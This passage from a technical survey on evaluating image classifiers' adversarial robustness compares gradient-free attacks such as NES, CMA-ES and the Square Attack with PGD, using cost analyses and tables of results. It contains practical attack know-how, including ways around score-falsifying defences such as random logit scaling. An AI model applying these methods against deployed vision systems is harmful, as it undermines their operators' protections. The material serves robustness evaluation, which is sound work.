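| 8,000 | 0.02% | 3 |

For a longer or shorter run, the attack stretches or compresses the schedule in proportion.

Squares suit convolutional networks because the first layer applies the same small filter to every patch of the image, and a change can alter a filter's output most when it fills the whole patch. If the filter is 3 by 3 and the attacker may alter 36 pixels, a 6-by-6 square contains 16 complete patches, a 4-by-9 rectangle contains 14 and a 3-by-12 rectangle contains 10. Scattered pixels would usually contain none. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that on an ordinary ResNet-50, squares needed fewer queries on average than rectangles, and far fewer than the same number of scattered pixels. The stripes also help.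 On one ImageNet network, they fooled the model on at least half of the images on which the attack succeeded, before the search tried any squares.

In an l2 ball the colour values share one budget, so increasing the perturbation in one place means reducing it elsewhere. The l2 version picks two square windows, removes the perturbation from one, and uses the freed budget to strengthen the other. The added pattern has two neighbouring centres of opposite sign and fades with distance from them. Before clipping, the total perturbation always has length ε.

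The Square Attack never estimates a gradient, so a zero or wildly wrong gradient doesn't affect it. But it rejects any change that makes the attack worse, so it gets stuck if two distant squares must change together and either change alone makes things worse. It also ignores the interior of the box. Suppose ε is 0.05 and a model errs only when a certain colour value has risen by between 0.01 and 0.03. The search would try changes of +0.05 and −0.05 and miss the failure, while PGD with short steps could find it. Andriushchenko and colleagues restrict the search to corners because successful l-infinity perturbations usually lie there, but this is an observation about typical networks.

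### What convergence theory gives

Most convergence results for these searches concern stationary points, where the gradient is zero. Roith and colleagues prove that NES and consensus hopping get arbitrarily close to a zero gradient at some point in the run if the loss is smooth and bounded, the steps shrink at a suitable rate, and every estimate uses infinitely many samples. With a constant step size, their proof doesn't guarantee that the gradient gets arbitrarily close to zero. They leave open the case of finitely many samples, which includes every real attack. The theorem is for unconstrained search, without projection into a ball.

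Andriushchenko and colleagues prove a similar result for random search, again for smooth losses and without projection. Their bound on the smallest expected gradient is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of iterations, so halving the bound takes four times as many iterations. The proof requires the random proposals to have some overlap with every possible gradient. The Square Attack's own proposals can fail this condition. If the gradient alternates in sign from pixel to pixel like a chessboard, the effects of recolouring a square with an even side length cancel exactly, so no such square makes progress to first order. The proof holds if every pixel in the square gets its own random sign, but that version needed about twice as many queries in practice as the original attack.

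Research on evolution strategies has mostly established how fast they converge on simple functions. A search converges linearly if its distance from the optimum shrinks by a roughly constant factor per step. Researchers first proved linear convergence for the (1+1)-ES on a perfectly round bowl and later for CMA-ES on elliptical bowls, which also have a single optimum. *Linear convergence of evolution strategies to local minima* (2026) goes beyond these functions for a simplified ES that adapts its step size but does not learn a covariance matrix. Its result concerns local minima, which correspond to local maxima in an attack because an attack maximises the loss.

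Results about the global optimum need stronger conditions. The main theorems for consensus-based optimisation describe the limit of infinitely many particles and rely on assumptions about the loss. SPSA has a global convergence proof, but Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that its assumptions do not hold exactly for attacks on neural networks, and they cite the proof only as a sign that finite perturbations can behave differently from exact gradients. Hansen does not make finding the global optimum the aim of CMA-ES, because it is "often neither feasible nor relevant in practice".

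A theorem about stationary points provides little information about robustness, even when its assumptions hold. A stationary point may be a low local maximum, a saddle point or part of a plateau. On a model whose softmax has saturated, the gradient of the cross-entropy is almost zero at the original image, so a search that never moved would satisfy the theorem's guarantee. Proving robustness requires an upper bound on the margin loss over the whole ball.

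Eventual global convergence does not provide that bound either. Uniform random sampling of the ball will find any misclassified region of positive volume with probability one if it runs forever, but a finite run can miss a small region.

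## How evolution strategies fail: dimension, queries and search space

A score-based search gets very little information from each query, and even a small CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 colour values to set. An attacker can respond by spending more queries or by searching a smaller space, but the smaller space may leave out the adversarial examples. The search also fails when the scores are flat, noisy or deliberately false.

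### The cost of dimension

Suppose the loss is linear near the current image, with gradient g. The slope that NES measures along a random Gaussian direction u is then exactly g·u, and the estimate from n directions is

$$\hat g=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(g\cdot u_i)\,u_i$$

On average this equals g. A single estimate is much longer than g, however, because each direction also adds a random component at right angles to it. In d dimensions,

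$$\mathbb{E}[\hat g\cdot g]=\|g\|^2,\qquad \mathbb{E}\|\hat g\|^2=\|g\|^2\,\frac{n+d+1}{n}$$

In the second formula, the product of each term with itself contributes (d + 2)/n in total, and the products of different terms contribute (n − 1)/n. Dividing the first expectation by ‖g‖ and by the square root of the second gives the approximate cosine between the estimate and the true gradient:

$$\cos(\hat g,g)\approx\sqrt{\frac{n}{n+d+1}}$$

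| Directions | Queries | CIFAR-10, d = 3,072 | ImageNet, d = 150,528 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 50 | 0.09 | 0.013 |
| 50 | 100 | 0.13 | 0.018 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| 5,000 | 10,000 | 0.79 | 0.18 |

The top row matches the usual NES attack, which draws 50 samples per step in opposite pairs. In the bottom row, a single estimate uses as many queries as a whole attack is usually allowed.

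On a linear loss, the cosine between the estimated and true gradients is also the fraction of progress that a step along the estimate makes compared with an equally long step along the true gradient. With 50 directions, that fraction is 13% on CIFAR-10 and less than 2% on ImageNet. Sign steps are no better. If every colour value has a slope of the same size, the estimate gets about 55% of the signs right on CIFAR-10 and 50.7% on ImageNet, compared with 50% for random guessing.

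*QEBA* (2020) proves a similar result for an attack that sees only labels. Its formula for n orthogonal directions is √(n/d) times a constant between 2/π and 1, which gives about 0.02 for 100 directions on ImageNet.

Such poor estimates can still fool ordinary classifiers, partly because the errors of successive steps tend to cancel. While the gradient stays the same, the sum of ten estimates is as accurate as one estimate from ten times as many directions. Ordinary classifiers are also easy to fool. When Qiu and colleagues attacked an undefended ResNet-50 with ε = 0.09, the median run of each of their three evolution strategies needed at most two queries, so random noise was usually enough. Attacking a model with wider margins, or with a gradient that changes direction quickly, may require more accuracy than the query limit allows.

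CMA-ES also has to estimate its covariance matrix. For CIFAR-10, the full matrix has 9.4 million entries, and 10,000 queries are far too few to estimate them, even though about half are duplicates. For ImageNet, the matrix has 22.7 billion entries and takes up about 181 GB at eight bytes per entry. *Power Homotopy for Zeroth-Order Non-Convex Optimizations* (2025) left CMA-ES out of its ImageNet comparison because the software required 165 GB of memory per iteration. Keeping only the diagonal solves the memory problem, but the matrix can then no longer represent which colour values should change together.

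### Smaller search spaces

Most attackers reduce d instead. Suppose the search covers only an m-dimensional subspace, and the part of the gradient inside it has ρ times the length of the whole gradient. The cosine becomes

$$\rho\,\sqrt{\frac{n}{n+m+1}}$$

When n is small, searching the subspace beats searching the full space only if ρ is greater than √(m/d). Qiu and colleagues searched over a 32 by 32 grid of tiles, each covering 7 by 7 pixels of an ImageNet picture, so m = 3,072 and the threshold is 1/7. A random subspace of that size would typically contain about 1/7 of the gradient's length, so the benefit comes from choosing a subspace in which gradients are concentrated. *QEBA* reports that the cosine is about 0.06 in a well-chosen subspace, three times its value in the full space.

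Tiles rely on neighbouring pixels having similar slopes. *Gradient Aligned Attacks via a Few Queries* (2022) describes an earlier attack that averages the gradient over neighbouring pixels for this reason, on the argument that part of the true gradient direction is enough. A tiled perturbation cannot vary within a tile, so a model with only fine-grained weaknesses would look robust. If the slopes alternate in sign like a chessboard, for example, a 7-by-7 tile has 25 slopes of one sign and 24 of the other, and recolouring the whole tile achieves only 1/49 of what the best pattern would.

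**Cosine-transform coefficients** describe the perturbation as a sum of waves. The attacker keeps only the coarsest waves, so this space also excludes fine detail. In an example from Roith and colleagues, 28 by 28 waves in three colours leave 2,352 numbers to set. In an l2 ball of radius 3, NES fooled three undefended ImageNet networks on 69% to 96% of images, while consensus-based optimisation fooled them on only 20% to 39%. When Roith and colleagues changed the random noise in consensus-based optimisation to alter one wave at a time, its success rates rose to between 59% and 84%.

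**Searching only the corners of the ball** keeps every dimension but allows only two values in each, +ε or −ε. This suits the l-infinity box but can fail badly in an l2 ball, where SignHunter, an attack that searches for the best combination of signs, uses the corners of a box that fits inside the ball. For a handwritten digit with 784 pixels and a radius of 2.5, every corner changes every pixel by 2.5/√784 ≈ 0.09, so the attack cannot concentrate the perturbation on a few pixels. On one MNIST network, Andriushchenko and colleagues measured 94.9% accuracy under SignHunter and 2.4% under the Square Attack.

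Square-shaped perturbations help by changing which candidates the search proposes. Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked an undefended ResNet-50 on 1,000 ImageNet images with ε = 0.05, changing one design choice at a time. Every version fooled the model on all the images within 10,000 queries, so the comparison shows only how many queries each version needed.

| Region changed | Signs | Starting pattern | Average queries | Median queries |
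|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered pixels | Independent | Stripes | 401 | 48 |
| Scattered pixels | Independent | Random | 393 | 132 |
| Scattered pixels | One per colour channel | Stripes | 339 | 53 |
| Square | Independent | Stripes | 153 | 15 |
| Rectangle | One per colour channel | Stripes | 93 | 16 |
| Square | One per colour channel | Random | 91 | 26 |
| Square | One per colour channel | Stripes | 73 | 11 |

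The average number of queries falls from 401 to 73, although the rule for accepting a proposal stays the same. Grouping the pixels into a square saves 248 queries, and giving each colour channel a single sign saves another 80. Both changes rely on knowledge of how convolutional networks respond to images, so the savings may not carry over to other kinds of model.

An attacker with a substitute network can still search the full input space but draw better directions. *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior* (2019) biases the random directions towards the substitute's gradient. If that gradient had a cosine similarity of 0.2 with the true gradient, it would be a better guide on ImageNet than 5,000 random directions. The substitute's gradient helps little if the substitute and the target have different weaknesses.

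### Comparing optimisers on undefended models

Differences between optimisers are clearest in small perturbation balls. The next table gives the success rates on ResNet-50 of Qiu and colleagues' attacks, which used tiles and were limited to 10,000 queries.

| ε | (1+1)-ES | NES | CMA-ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 22% | 36% | 84% |
| 0.03 | 49% | 71% | 99.6% |
| 0.05 | 71% | 90% | 99.9% |
| 0.09 | 95% | 99% | 100% |

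Targeted attacks, which must produce one particular wrong class, are harder still. The (1+1)-ES succeeded on 6% of images, NES on 4% and CMA-ES on 77%.

The 4% success rate reflects Qiu and colleagues' settings more than NES itself. Roith and colleagues' NES succeeded in 99.2% of targeted attacks against the same architecture. They allowed 100,000 queries, but the median successful run needed only 5,305, so the higher limit does not explain most of the gap. The more likely reason is again that Qiu and colleagues took only one sample per step.

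Roith and colleagues also compared NES with consensus-based optimisation, running both at low resolution with ε = 0.05. The query averages below include each failed run at the full query limit, which was 10,000 for untargeted attacks and 100,000 for targeted ones.

| Attack and network | NES failures | NES queries | Consensus failures | Consensus queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, Inception v3 | 1.6% | 1,510 | 1.5% | 561 |
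| Untargeted, ResNet-50 | 0.2% | 1,054 | 0.1% | 259 |
| Untargeted, VGG-16 | 0.1% | 733 | 0.01% | 144 |
| Targeted, Inception v3 | 1.7% | 10,452 | 3.5% | 16,185 |
| Targeted, ResNet-50 | 0.8% | 5,971 | 0.9% | 6,329 |
| Targeted, VGG-16 | 0.1% | 4,668 | 0.2% | 3,595 |

Roith and colleagues conclude that consensus-based optimisation performs worst on targeted ImageNet attacks, but only the Inception results show this clearly. On ResNet-50 the two methods are close, and on VGG-16 the consensus method needed fewer queries. In an earlier study they cite, CMA-ES with a full covariance matrix had no failures on the targeted Inception task and averaged 6,662 queries.

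Changing the search space can matter more than changing the optimiser. NES failed on 0.2% of untargeted ResNet-50 attacks in a low-resolution search space, but on 17.2% when Roith and colleagues used it to choose the sizes and positions of 50 squares. The consensus method failed on 9.5% in that second space. When they let it add random squares to the image, as the Square Attack does, it had no failures and needed 96 queries on average, compared with 73 for the Square Attack.

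### One pixel and scene parameters

Evolutionary searches face obstacles besides high dimension. A one-pixel attack on an ImageNet picture sets only five numbers, two for the pixel's position and three for its colour. The original version used differential evolution, which proposes new candidates by adding the difference between two members of a population to a third. Roith and colleagues compared it with other searches on 1,000 images, allowing 40,000 queries per image on AlexNet and 10,000 on the other two networks. The table gives success rates.

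| Search | Inception v3 | VGG-16 | AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 2.5% | 3.1% | 1.7% |
| (1+1)-ES with occasional long jumps | 4.3% | 4.8% | 5.9% |
| Consensus-based optimisation | 7.5% | 11.0% | 15.0% |
| Differential evolution | 7.1% | 11.1% | 15.4% |

In five dimensions, the cosine formula gives 0.90 for 25 directions, so NES should estimate a smooth gradient well. But the loss changes abruptly as the pixel moves. With Roith and colleagues' usual σ of 0.001, a typical sample shifts the pixel by about a fifth of its width, so the pixel usually stays in the same place. NES can therefore adjust the colour but gets almost no information about better positions. The other searches spread their candidates across the image or make long jumps.

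An evaluator who suspects that all of these searches miss successes could try every position with only the two extreme changes in each colour. That takes 2³ × 224² = 401,408 queries, ten times the AlexNet limit.

A similar difficulty arises when the adversary changes the scene in front of the camera. In *Adversarial robustness in discontinuous spaces via alternating sampling & descent* (2023), Venkatesh, Wong and Kolter attacked a classifier of computer-generated traffic signs. One version changed seven parameters for the camera and light position, and another changed 17, including the light's colour and the sign's material. A small camera rotation can reveal part of the background, so the loss has jumps that trap PGD.

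Their attack alternates between CMA-ES and PGD. CMA-ES samples several scenes, PGD improves each with a few gradient steps, and CMA-ES then shifts and reshapes its distribution towards the best results.

| Attack | Evaluations | Accuracy, 7 parameters | Accuracy, 17 parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 225 | 60% | 38% |
| CMA-ES | 225 | 53% | 32% |
| PGD from random starts | 225 | 51% | 23% |
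| CMA-ES alternating with PGD | 225 | 46% | 20% |
| Grid search | 16,300 | 35% | – |
| Grid search with PGD | 15,300 | 27% | – |

Combining evolution strategies with PGD worked better than using either alone. However, the comparison somewhat favours attacks that use PGD, because a gradient step counts as one evaluation but also needs a backward pass. The combination still missed many failures. With seven parameters, a grid search with PGD lowered accuracy by another 19 points, using 68 times as many evaluations. A grid search is impractical with 17 parameters, because even three values for each would give 129 million scenes.

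Venkatesh and colleagues also placed a 4-by-4-pixel patch on CIFAR-10 images. Accuracy was 52% when CMA-ES chose both the patch's position and its contents, and 22% when CMA-ES chose only the position and PGD filled in the patch. PGD from random positions left accuracy at 28%, so most of the drop from 52% to 22% came from using gradients for the contents.

### Flat and noisy scores

Finite differences can come out as zero when a model rounds its outputs. The scores from an opposite pair of queries differ by about 2σ‖g‖, which is 0.002 when σ = 0.001 and the gradient has length 1. If the model rounds its scores to two decimal places, both queries return the same number unless the true score is very close to a rounding threshold, so NES measures a slope of zero in nearly every direction. Raising σ to 0.01 increases the typical difference to 0.02, which is large enough to still show after rounding,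 but it also blurs small adversarial regions.

Noise in the scores has a larger effect than its size suggests, because NES divides each difference by 2σ. If every returned loss contains independent noise with standard deviation s, the cosine falls to about

$$\sqrt{\frac{n}{n+1+d\,(1+r)}},\qquad r=\frac{s^2}{2\sigma^2\|g\|^2}$$

With s = 0.01, σ = 0.001 and a gradient of length 1, r is 50. Fifty directions on CIFAR-10 then give a cosine of 0.018, the same as fifty directions give on ImageNet without noise. Raising σ to 0.01 lowers r to 0.5 and raises the cosine to 0.10.

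*Thwarting finite difference adversarial attacks with output randomization* (2019) reports that adding random noise to the outputs defeated two finite difference attacks, one of them based on NES, even when the attacks were adapted to the noise. The formula suggests that this protection depends on the attacker's query budget, because noise that averages to zero only increases the number of queries needed. An evaluator who has the model can also switch the noise off.

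### Defences that falsify scores

Some defences aim specifically at searches that read scores. They attract interest because, according to *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026), attacks that read scores are generally stronger than those that see only labels. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) divides existing defences into two types. A preprocessing defence changes the input, usually at random, before the model classifies it, which can reduce accuracy on ordinary images. A postprocessing defence keeps the model's prediction and changes only the loss that the attacker observes:

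$$L_{\text{observed}}(x)=D\big(L_{\text{real}}(x)\big)$$

*Adversarial Attack on Attackers* (2022) describes a postprocessing defence that divides the possible loss values into small intervals and alters the returned loss within each one, so that an attacker who follows the returned values moves in the wrong direction. The defence is attractive for a public service because it barely changes the model's stated confidence and can make that confidence more accurate.

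*Random Logit Scaling* (2026) multiplies all the logits by a random positive factor, which leaves their ranking unchanged. Suppose the true class leads by 2.00 at one point and by 1.98 at a second, which is slightly better for the attacker. If the factors are 0.9 and 1.1, the attacker sees leads of 1.80 and 2.18 and prefers the wrong point. The difference of logits ratio (DLR) should prevent this error because such scaling does not affect it. An attacker who receives only probabilities can compute the DLR from their logarithms, which differ from the scaled logits by a constant that cancels in the ratio's subtractions.

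Postprocessing cannot improve true robust accuracy if it never changes the predicted class. Every adversarial example for the original model remains one for the defended model, so any rise in measured robust accuracy comes only from making those examples harder to find. These defences may still be useful against an outsider who can make only a limited number of queries. If the threat model gives the adversary the full model, the evaluator should remove the postprocessing and attack the original logits. An evaluator without access to the model can instead use a search that relies only on predicted labels. Dong and colleagues list two evolutionary attacks of this kind: SparseEvo, which changes only a few pixels, and EvoIBA, which runs CMA-ES near the decision boundary.

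### Averages that leave out failures

Papers on query-based attacks often average the number of queries over successful runs only. This favours a search that succeeds quickly on easy images and gives up on the rest. On ResNet-50 with ε = 0.05, Qiu and colleagues' (1+1)-ES averaged 89 queries per success and CMA-ES 281, which makes the (1+1)-ES look three times as fast. But it succeeded on only 71% of images. Counting each failure as the full 10,000 queries gives

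$$0.707\times 89+0.293\times 10{,}000\approx 2{,}990$$

while the same average for CMA-ES is 294.

The corrected figure depends heavily on the query limit, since raising the limit to 20,000 would nearly double it if no further attacks succeeded. Andriushchenko and colleagues make a better comparison by counting only the images on which all the attacks succeed. In an l2 ball on Inception v3, the Square Attack averaged 1,100 queries per success and SimBA averaged 651, but SimBA failed on 35.5% of the images and the Square Attack on only 7.1%. On the images where the Square Attack, SimBA and a third attack all succeeded, the Square Attack averaged 352 queries and SimBA 647. This comparison leaves out the hard images, so the failure rates should be reported with it.

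### Global and Bayesian optimisers

Two studies from 2026 tried more general optimisers. Zarzecki and Arabas (2026), in *Large-scale Testing Global Optimization Methods with Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, tested seven of them on undefended classifiers. The seven included a genetic algorithm and four versions of differential evolution, but not NES or CMA-ES. Each run used a population of 500 and up to 500 iterations. At ε = 0.01, no optimiser fooled the CIFAR-10 model on more than about 5% of images, and none fooled the ImageNet model on any image.

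The results for larger balls suggest that the optimisers were at fault. Without a penalty on the size of the perturbation, differential evolution succeeded on 29% of CIFAR-10 images at ε = 0.1. All of these successes came at the first step, so the later steps added nothing to the random starting population. Roith and colleagues' NES attacked a different undefended CIFAR-10 network in a ball half that size and succeeded on every image, even though it had to make the network predict a chosen class. Zarzecki and Arabas used default settings throughout and searched the full image, and they propose tuning the methods as a next step. Their success rates move in steps of 1.3 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 5 on ImageNet, which suggests that they tested about 77 and 20 images, respectively.

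One argument for treating attacks as a global optimisation problem is that 1,000 runs of a local search ended at different perturbations. Each run searches until it finds a misclassification, then shrinks the perturbation one colour value at a time. Even with a straight decision boundary, different runs could end at different points on it, so the different endpoints do not prove that there are many separate optima.

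Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model of the loss to all past queries and uses it to choose the next one. *GRAPE* (Suwandi and Yin, 2026) first makes a few queries that should reduce uncertainty about the gradient the most. It then steps in the direction expected to improve the loss the most, if it improves the loss at all. Earlier methods chose the direction most likely to improve the loss, which can favour tiny gains. For example, slopes of −2 ± 1 and −0.2 ± 0.1 are equally likely to be downhill, but the expected improvement is ten times larger for the first.

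Suwandi and Yin's method needed an average of 216 queries on MNIST and 341 on CIFAR-10. The next best Bayesian method needed 719 and 1,123, and random search needed 1,971 and 3,222. However, these attacks were easy because the models had no defence and the CIFAR-10 ball had ε = 0.2, more than six times the standard 8/255. The search space also had 1,024 dimensions, a third of the full image. The study did not compare the method with NES, CMA-ES or the Square Attack, so it does not show whether the method would beat the usual attacks, or find anything they miss in a smaller ball.

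### What a failed run is worth

A failed search is stronger evidence that an image is robust if the same search succeeds more often on vulnerable images. Suppose an evaluator thinks an image has a 50% chance of being vulnerable. If the search succeeds on 90% of vulnerable images, a failure lowers that chance to 0.05/0.55, or about 9%. If it succeeds on only 4%, a failure lowers the chance only to 49%. Qiu and colleagues' NES had this 4% success rate in targeted attacks on a network that better-tuned searches almost always fooled.

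An evaluator can estimate this detection rate by running the search on images that PGD has already broken, with the same model, ε and query limit. If the rate is low, the evaluator should try more samples per step, a different σ or another search space before treating the search's failures as strong evidence of robustness. If PGD has broken too few images for the test, the evaluator can use a version of the model without its defence, though its vulnerable images will probably be easier to break.

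Even a high success rate on the images that PGD breaks is limited evidence, because those images may be the easy ones. A search over tiles could find adversarial examples for nearly all of them and still miss every image whose only adversarial examples have fine detail. Repeating the search in a second space, such as squares, tests for that particular gap. If both searches fail, the image is less likely to be vulnerable, but the two failures aren't independent evidence, because a small or isolated adversarial region can defeat both searches.

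## Reading the cases where the two optimisers disagree

A model's accuracy under PGD rarely matches its accuracy under a gradient-free search. Misleading gradients can cause the gap, but so can differences in computation or loss. An evaluator should rule out those differences before attributing the gap to the gradients.

### A common unit of cost

A forward pass, or one query, is a convenient unit for comparing the two optimisers' compute. Each PGD step needs a forward pass and a backward pass. In training, a backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, because it calculates the gradient of the loss for both the inputs and the weights of each layer. By this rule, one gradient takes about as much compute as three queries. The rule somewhat overstates PGD's compute, because an attack holds the weights fixed and can skip their gradients.

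At this rate, 100 PGD steps with five restarts use as much compute as 1,500 forward passes per image. The gradient-free runs compared here mostly had budgets of between 5,000 and about a million forward passes per image. An attack can stop early on images it breaks, but it uses its full budget on each image that survives.

It also matters which images each attack breaks. Let A_both be the accuracy when an image counts as robust only if both attacks fail on it. Then

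$$\text{broken only by the gradient-free search}=A_{\text{PGD}}-A_{\text{both}}$$

$$\text{broken only by PGD}=A_{\text{gradient-free}}-A_{\text{both}}$$

Two attacks can leave the same accuracy and still break different images, and only A_both reveals this.

### Where PGD is enough

The cleanest comparison comes from Uesato and colleagues, whose PGD and SPSA attacks used the same margin loss and optimiser (Adam) and differed mainly in how they obtained the gradient. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had 47% accuracy under PGD and 51% under SPSA, and 0.2% of images were broken only by SPSA. A_both is therefore about 46.8%, and the images that only PGD broke make up about 4.2%. Out of 1,000 test images, that is roughly 42 broken only by PGD and 2 only by SPSA.

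SPSA used far more computation than PGD. Both attacks ran for up to 100 steps, but each SPSA step used 8,192 samples. For an image that survived, SPSA made at least 819,200 queries, while PGD used the equivalent of 300.

With 8,192 samples, SPSA follows the true gradient closely. For a linear loss, the cosine similarity between its estimate and the true gradient is 0.76 if the samples are single queries and 0.85 if they are pairs. PGD and SPSA therefore moved in similar ways, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between PGD and a search that moves differently.

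The Square Attack is such a search. Croce and Hein ran it on another adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, which its designers had released for a public contest. The contest's leaderboard, *CIFAR10 challenge* (2017), lists the results of FGSM and ordinary PGD on the same network. The table combines the two sets of results.

| Attack | Forward passes per image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, one step | 3 | 55.55% |
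| PGD, 20 steps | 60 | 47.04% |
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy, 100 steps | 300 | 44.75% |
| PGD, 20 steps, 10 restarts | 600 | 45.21% |
| Auto-PGD, targeted DLR, 9 runs of 100 steps | 2,700 | 44.28% |
| Square Attack | 5,000 | 53.10% |

With 5,000 queries, the Square Attack did only about 2.5 points better than a single gradient step. It also added very little to PGD. All four attacks in AutoAttack together reduced accuracy to 44.04%, so of the 10,000 images, the Square Attack broke at most 24 (0.24%) that targeted Auto-PGD had missed.

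The gap was wider on an adversarially trained ImageNet network at 4/255, where targeted Auto-PGD reduced accuracy to 27.7% and the Square Attack reduced it to 46.8%. On all six networks that Croce and Hein tested in l2 balls, the four attacks together reduced accuracy no further than targeted Auto-PGD did alone.

In *When Normalization Selects the Sign*, Friedewald, Alla and colleagues (2026) report an even more lopsided result. They attacked a small classifier that detects false data in power-grid measurements and includes a four-qubit quantum circuit, which they simulated exactly. For every example and perturbation limit, they ran both PGD and SPSA and kept the attack with the higher cross-entropy. PGD produced 3,198 of the 3,200 attacks they kept, and SPSA the other two.

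These counts overstate the difference between the two attacks. The attack with the higher loss was counted as the winner, even if both attacks fooled the model and PGD's loss was only slightly higher. The counts therefore do not give the number of examples that only PGD broke.

SPSA was also weak. Each attack had ten steps and no restarts. PGD's step size scaled with the perturbation limit, so its ten steps could cover 2.5 times the limit. SPSA's listed step sizes started at 0.02 and shrank, adding up to about 0.089. If those sizes cap how far each coefficient can move, SPSA could not have reached the edge of the ball at the two largest limits, 0.1125 and 0.15.

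The problem also suited PGD, because the search had only ten dimensions and the simulator supplied accurate gradients of a smooth function. The result is good evidence that PGD's gradients work on this model, but it doesn't rule out failures that a better gradient-free search would find. Friedewald and colleagues warn that stronger attacks could lower their accuracies.

### Where PGD has no usable gradient

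SPSA's best-known successes are on defences that clean the image before classifying it. Uesato and colleagues used it to reduce PixelDefend's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 75% to 10%, and that of a JPEG defence on ImageNet from 15% to 0% at 2/255. The 75% and 15% figures come from transferred examples, not from PGD attacks on the defended models. The researchers made these examples on the undefended classifier, using FGSM for PixelDefend and PGD for JPEG, and then passed them through the defence.

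SPSA therefore changed two things at once, because it worked without gradients and attacked the cleaning step and the classifier together. The second change alone can be enough to break a defence, since the same study's autoencoder defence failed completely once PGD attacked the whole model.

PGD could not attack the JPEG or PixelDefend defences directly, because neither provides a usable gradient. SPSA was a practical way to attack models with these defences in place, but BPDA, which substitutes an approximate gradient, was about as effective on PixelDefend.

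The 10% figure for PixelDefend is also imprecise. The defence is so slow that Uesato and colleagues could test only 100 images, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5% to 18%. They also used their own, faster version of the cleaning step. They suggest that, because the defence takes so much computation, attacks may miss failures that a longer search would find.

### Where another loss removes the disagreement

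The Square Attack uses the margin loss, whereas PGD usually uses cross-entropy, so a gap between them may come from the loss rather than the search method. We can check this with Croce and Hein's results for 28 CIFAR-10 networks in l-infinity balls. The Square Attack left a lower accuracy than Auto-PGD with cross-entropy on seven of them. The table lists these networks by designer and adds Auto-PGD with the DLR loss and five restarts, which takes 1,500 forward passes.

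| Network | Accuracy without attack | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pang and colleagues, version A | 93.52% | 89.48% | 0.49% | 35.82% |
| Atzmon and colleagues | 81.30% | 79.67% | 44.50% | 47.99% |
| Zhang and Xu | 90.25% | 71.40% | 49.40% | 66.88% |
| Wang and Zhang | 92.82% | 69.62% | 36.58% | 66.77% |
| Zhang and Wang | 89.98% | 64.42% | 48.96% | 59.12% |
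| Pang and colleagues, version B | 80.89% | 57.07% | 44.56% | 49.73% |
| Xiao and colleagues | 79.28% | 39.99% | 31.27% | 20.44% |

The Square Attack had correctly exposed a problem with PGD, but Auto-PGD with DLR beat the Square Attack on six of the seven networks. On version A of Pang and colleagues' network, the Square Attack showed that 89.48% was far too high, but its own figure of 35.82% was also far too high.

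The five restarts may explain part of the improvement, since the cross-entropy attack had only one run. Even so, the DLR attack used less than a third as much compute as the Square Attack.

Xiao and colleagues' k-winners-take-all defence was the only one on which the gradient-free search still did better than PGD. Its rough loss surface makes the gradient unreliable whichever loss function is used, so PGD needs averaged gradients instead.

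### Where gradients exist but mislead

The largest gap that restarts failed to close comes from an MNIST network adversarially trained for l-infinity changes of up to 0.3. Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked it with l2-bounded changes instead. They gave each gradient-free attack 10,000 queries and ran PGD once, ten times and 100 times.

| Attack | ε = 2.0 | ε = 2.5 | ε = 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
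| PGD, 1 run | 79.6% | 69.2% | 57.6% |
| PGD, 10 runs | 67.4% | 51.3% | 29.8% |
| PGD, 100 runs | 59.8% | 36.0% | 12.7% |
| SignHunter | 95.9% | 94.9% | 93.8% |
| SimBA | 87.6% | 75.8% | 58.1% |
| Bandits | 80.1% | 32.4% | 12.5% |
| Square Attack | 16.7% | 2.4% | 0.6% |

PGD's gradients were of some use at ε = 2.5, where a single run broke more than a quarter of the images. But the chance of success varied greatly between images. Ten runs left 51.3% of them unbroken, whereas they would have left only about 2.5% (0.692¹⁰) if every run had the same 69.2% chance of failing on every image. Restarts helped on images where PGD sometimes succeeded but did little where it almost never did. Each tenfold increase in restarts lowered accuracy by 15 to 18 points at this ε, so even 1,000 runs would probably have left about 20% of the images unbroken.

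The l-infinity training may explain PGD's trouble. A network trained to withstand changes of 0.3 to every pixel may barely respond to smaller ones, so its loss would be nearly flat for the small, spread-out changes that PGD tries first. An l2 ball of radius 2.5 also allows a change of 0.6 to each of 17 pixels, twice the per-pixel change used in training. The Square Attack proposes concentrated changes like these from the start.

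The other three gradient-free attacks did much worse. Bandits, which estimates gradients from finite differences and reuses earlier estimates, roughly matched 100 PGD runs at the two larger radii. SimBA changes one pixel at a time, keeps each change that helps, and cannot undo a poor choice. Each change in this test had size 0.5, so about 25 of them reached the edge of the ball of radius 2.5. At every radius, the network's accuracy was higher under SimBA than under a single PGD run. An evaluator who checked PGD only against SimBA or SignHunter would have seen PGD do better and found no sign of a problem, although the network had almost no robustness at ε = 2.5.

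PGD can also fail because most starting points lead to poor local maxima. Two defences have this effect. Clean logit pairing trains the network to give similar logits to different images, and logit squeezing trains it to keep all its logits small. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested both, with l-infinity limits of 0.3 on MNIST and 16/255 on CIFAR-10. "Many runs" in the table means 10,000 on MNIST and 100 on CIFAR-10.

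| Model | PGD, 1 run | PGD, many runs | Bandits | SignHunter | Square Attack, 1 run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit pairing, MNIST | 62.4% | 4.1% | 33.3% | 62.1% | 6.1% |
| Logit squeezing, MNIST | 70.6% | 5.0% | 37.3% | 65.7% | 2.6% |
| Logit pairing, CIFAR-10 | 2.8% | 0.0% | 14.3% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Logit squeezing, CIFAR-10 | 27.0% | 1.7% | 27.7% | 13.2% | 7.2% |

With enough restarts, PGD did better here than the Square Attack on three of the four models. On MNIST, however, this took a lot of computation. The Square Attack had 20,000 queries per image, while 10,000 PGD runs would need 30,000 forward passes even if each run took only one step. An evaluator with limited compute would have learned more from one Square Attack run than from a few dozen PGD restarts.

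### The MNIST challenge

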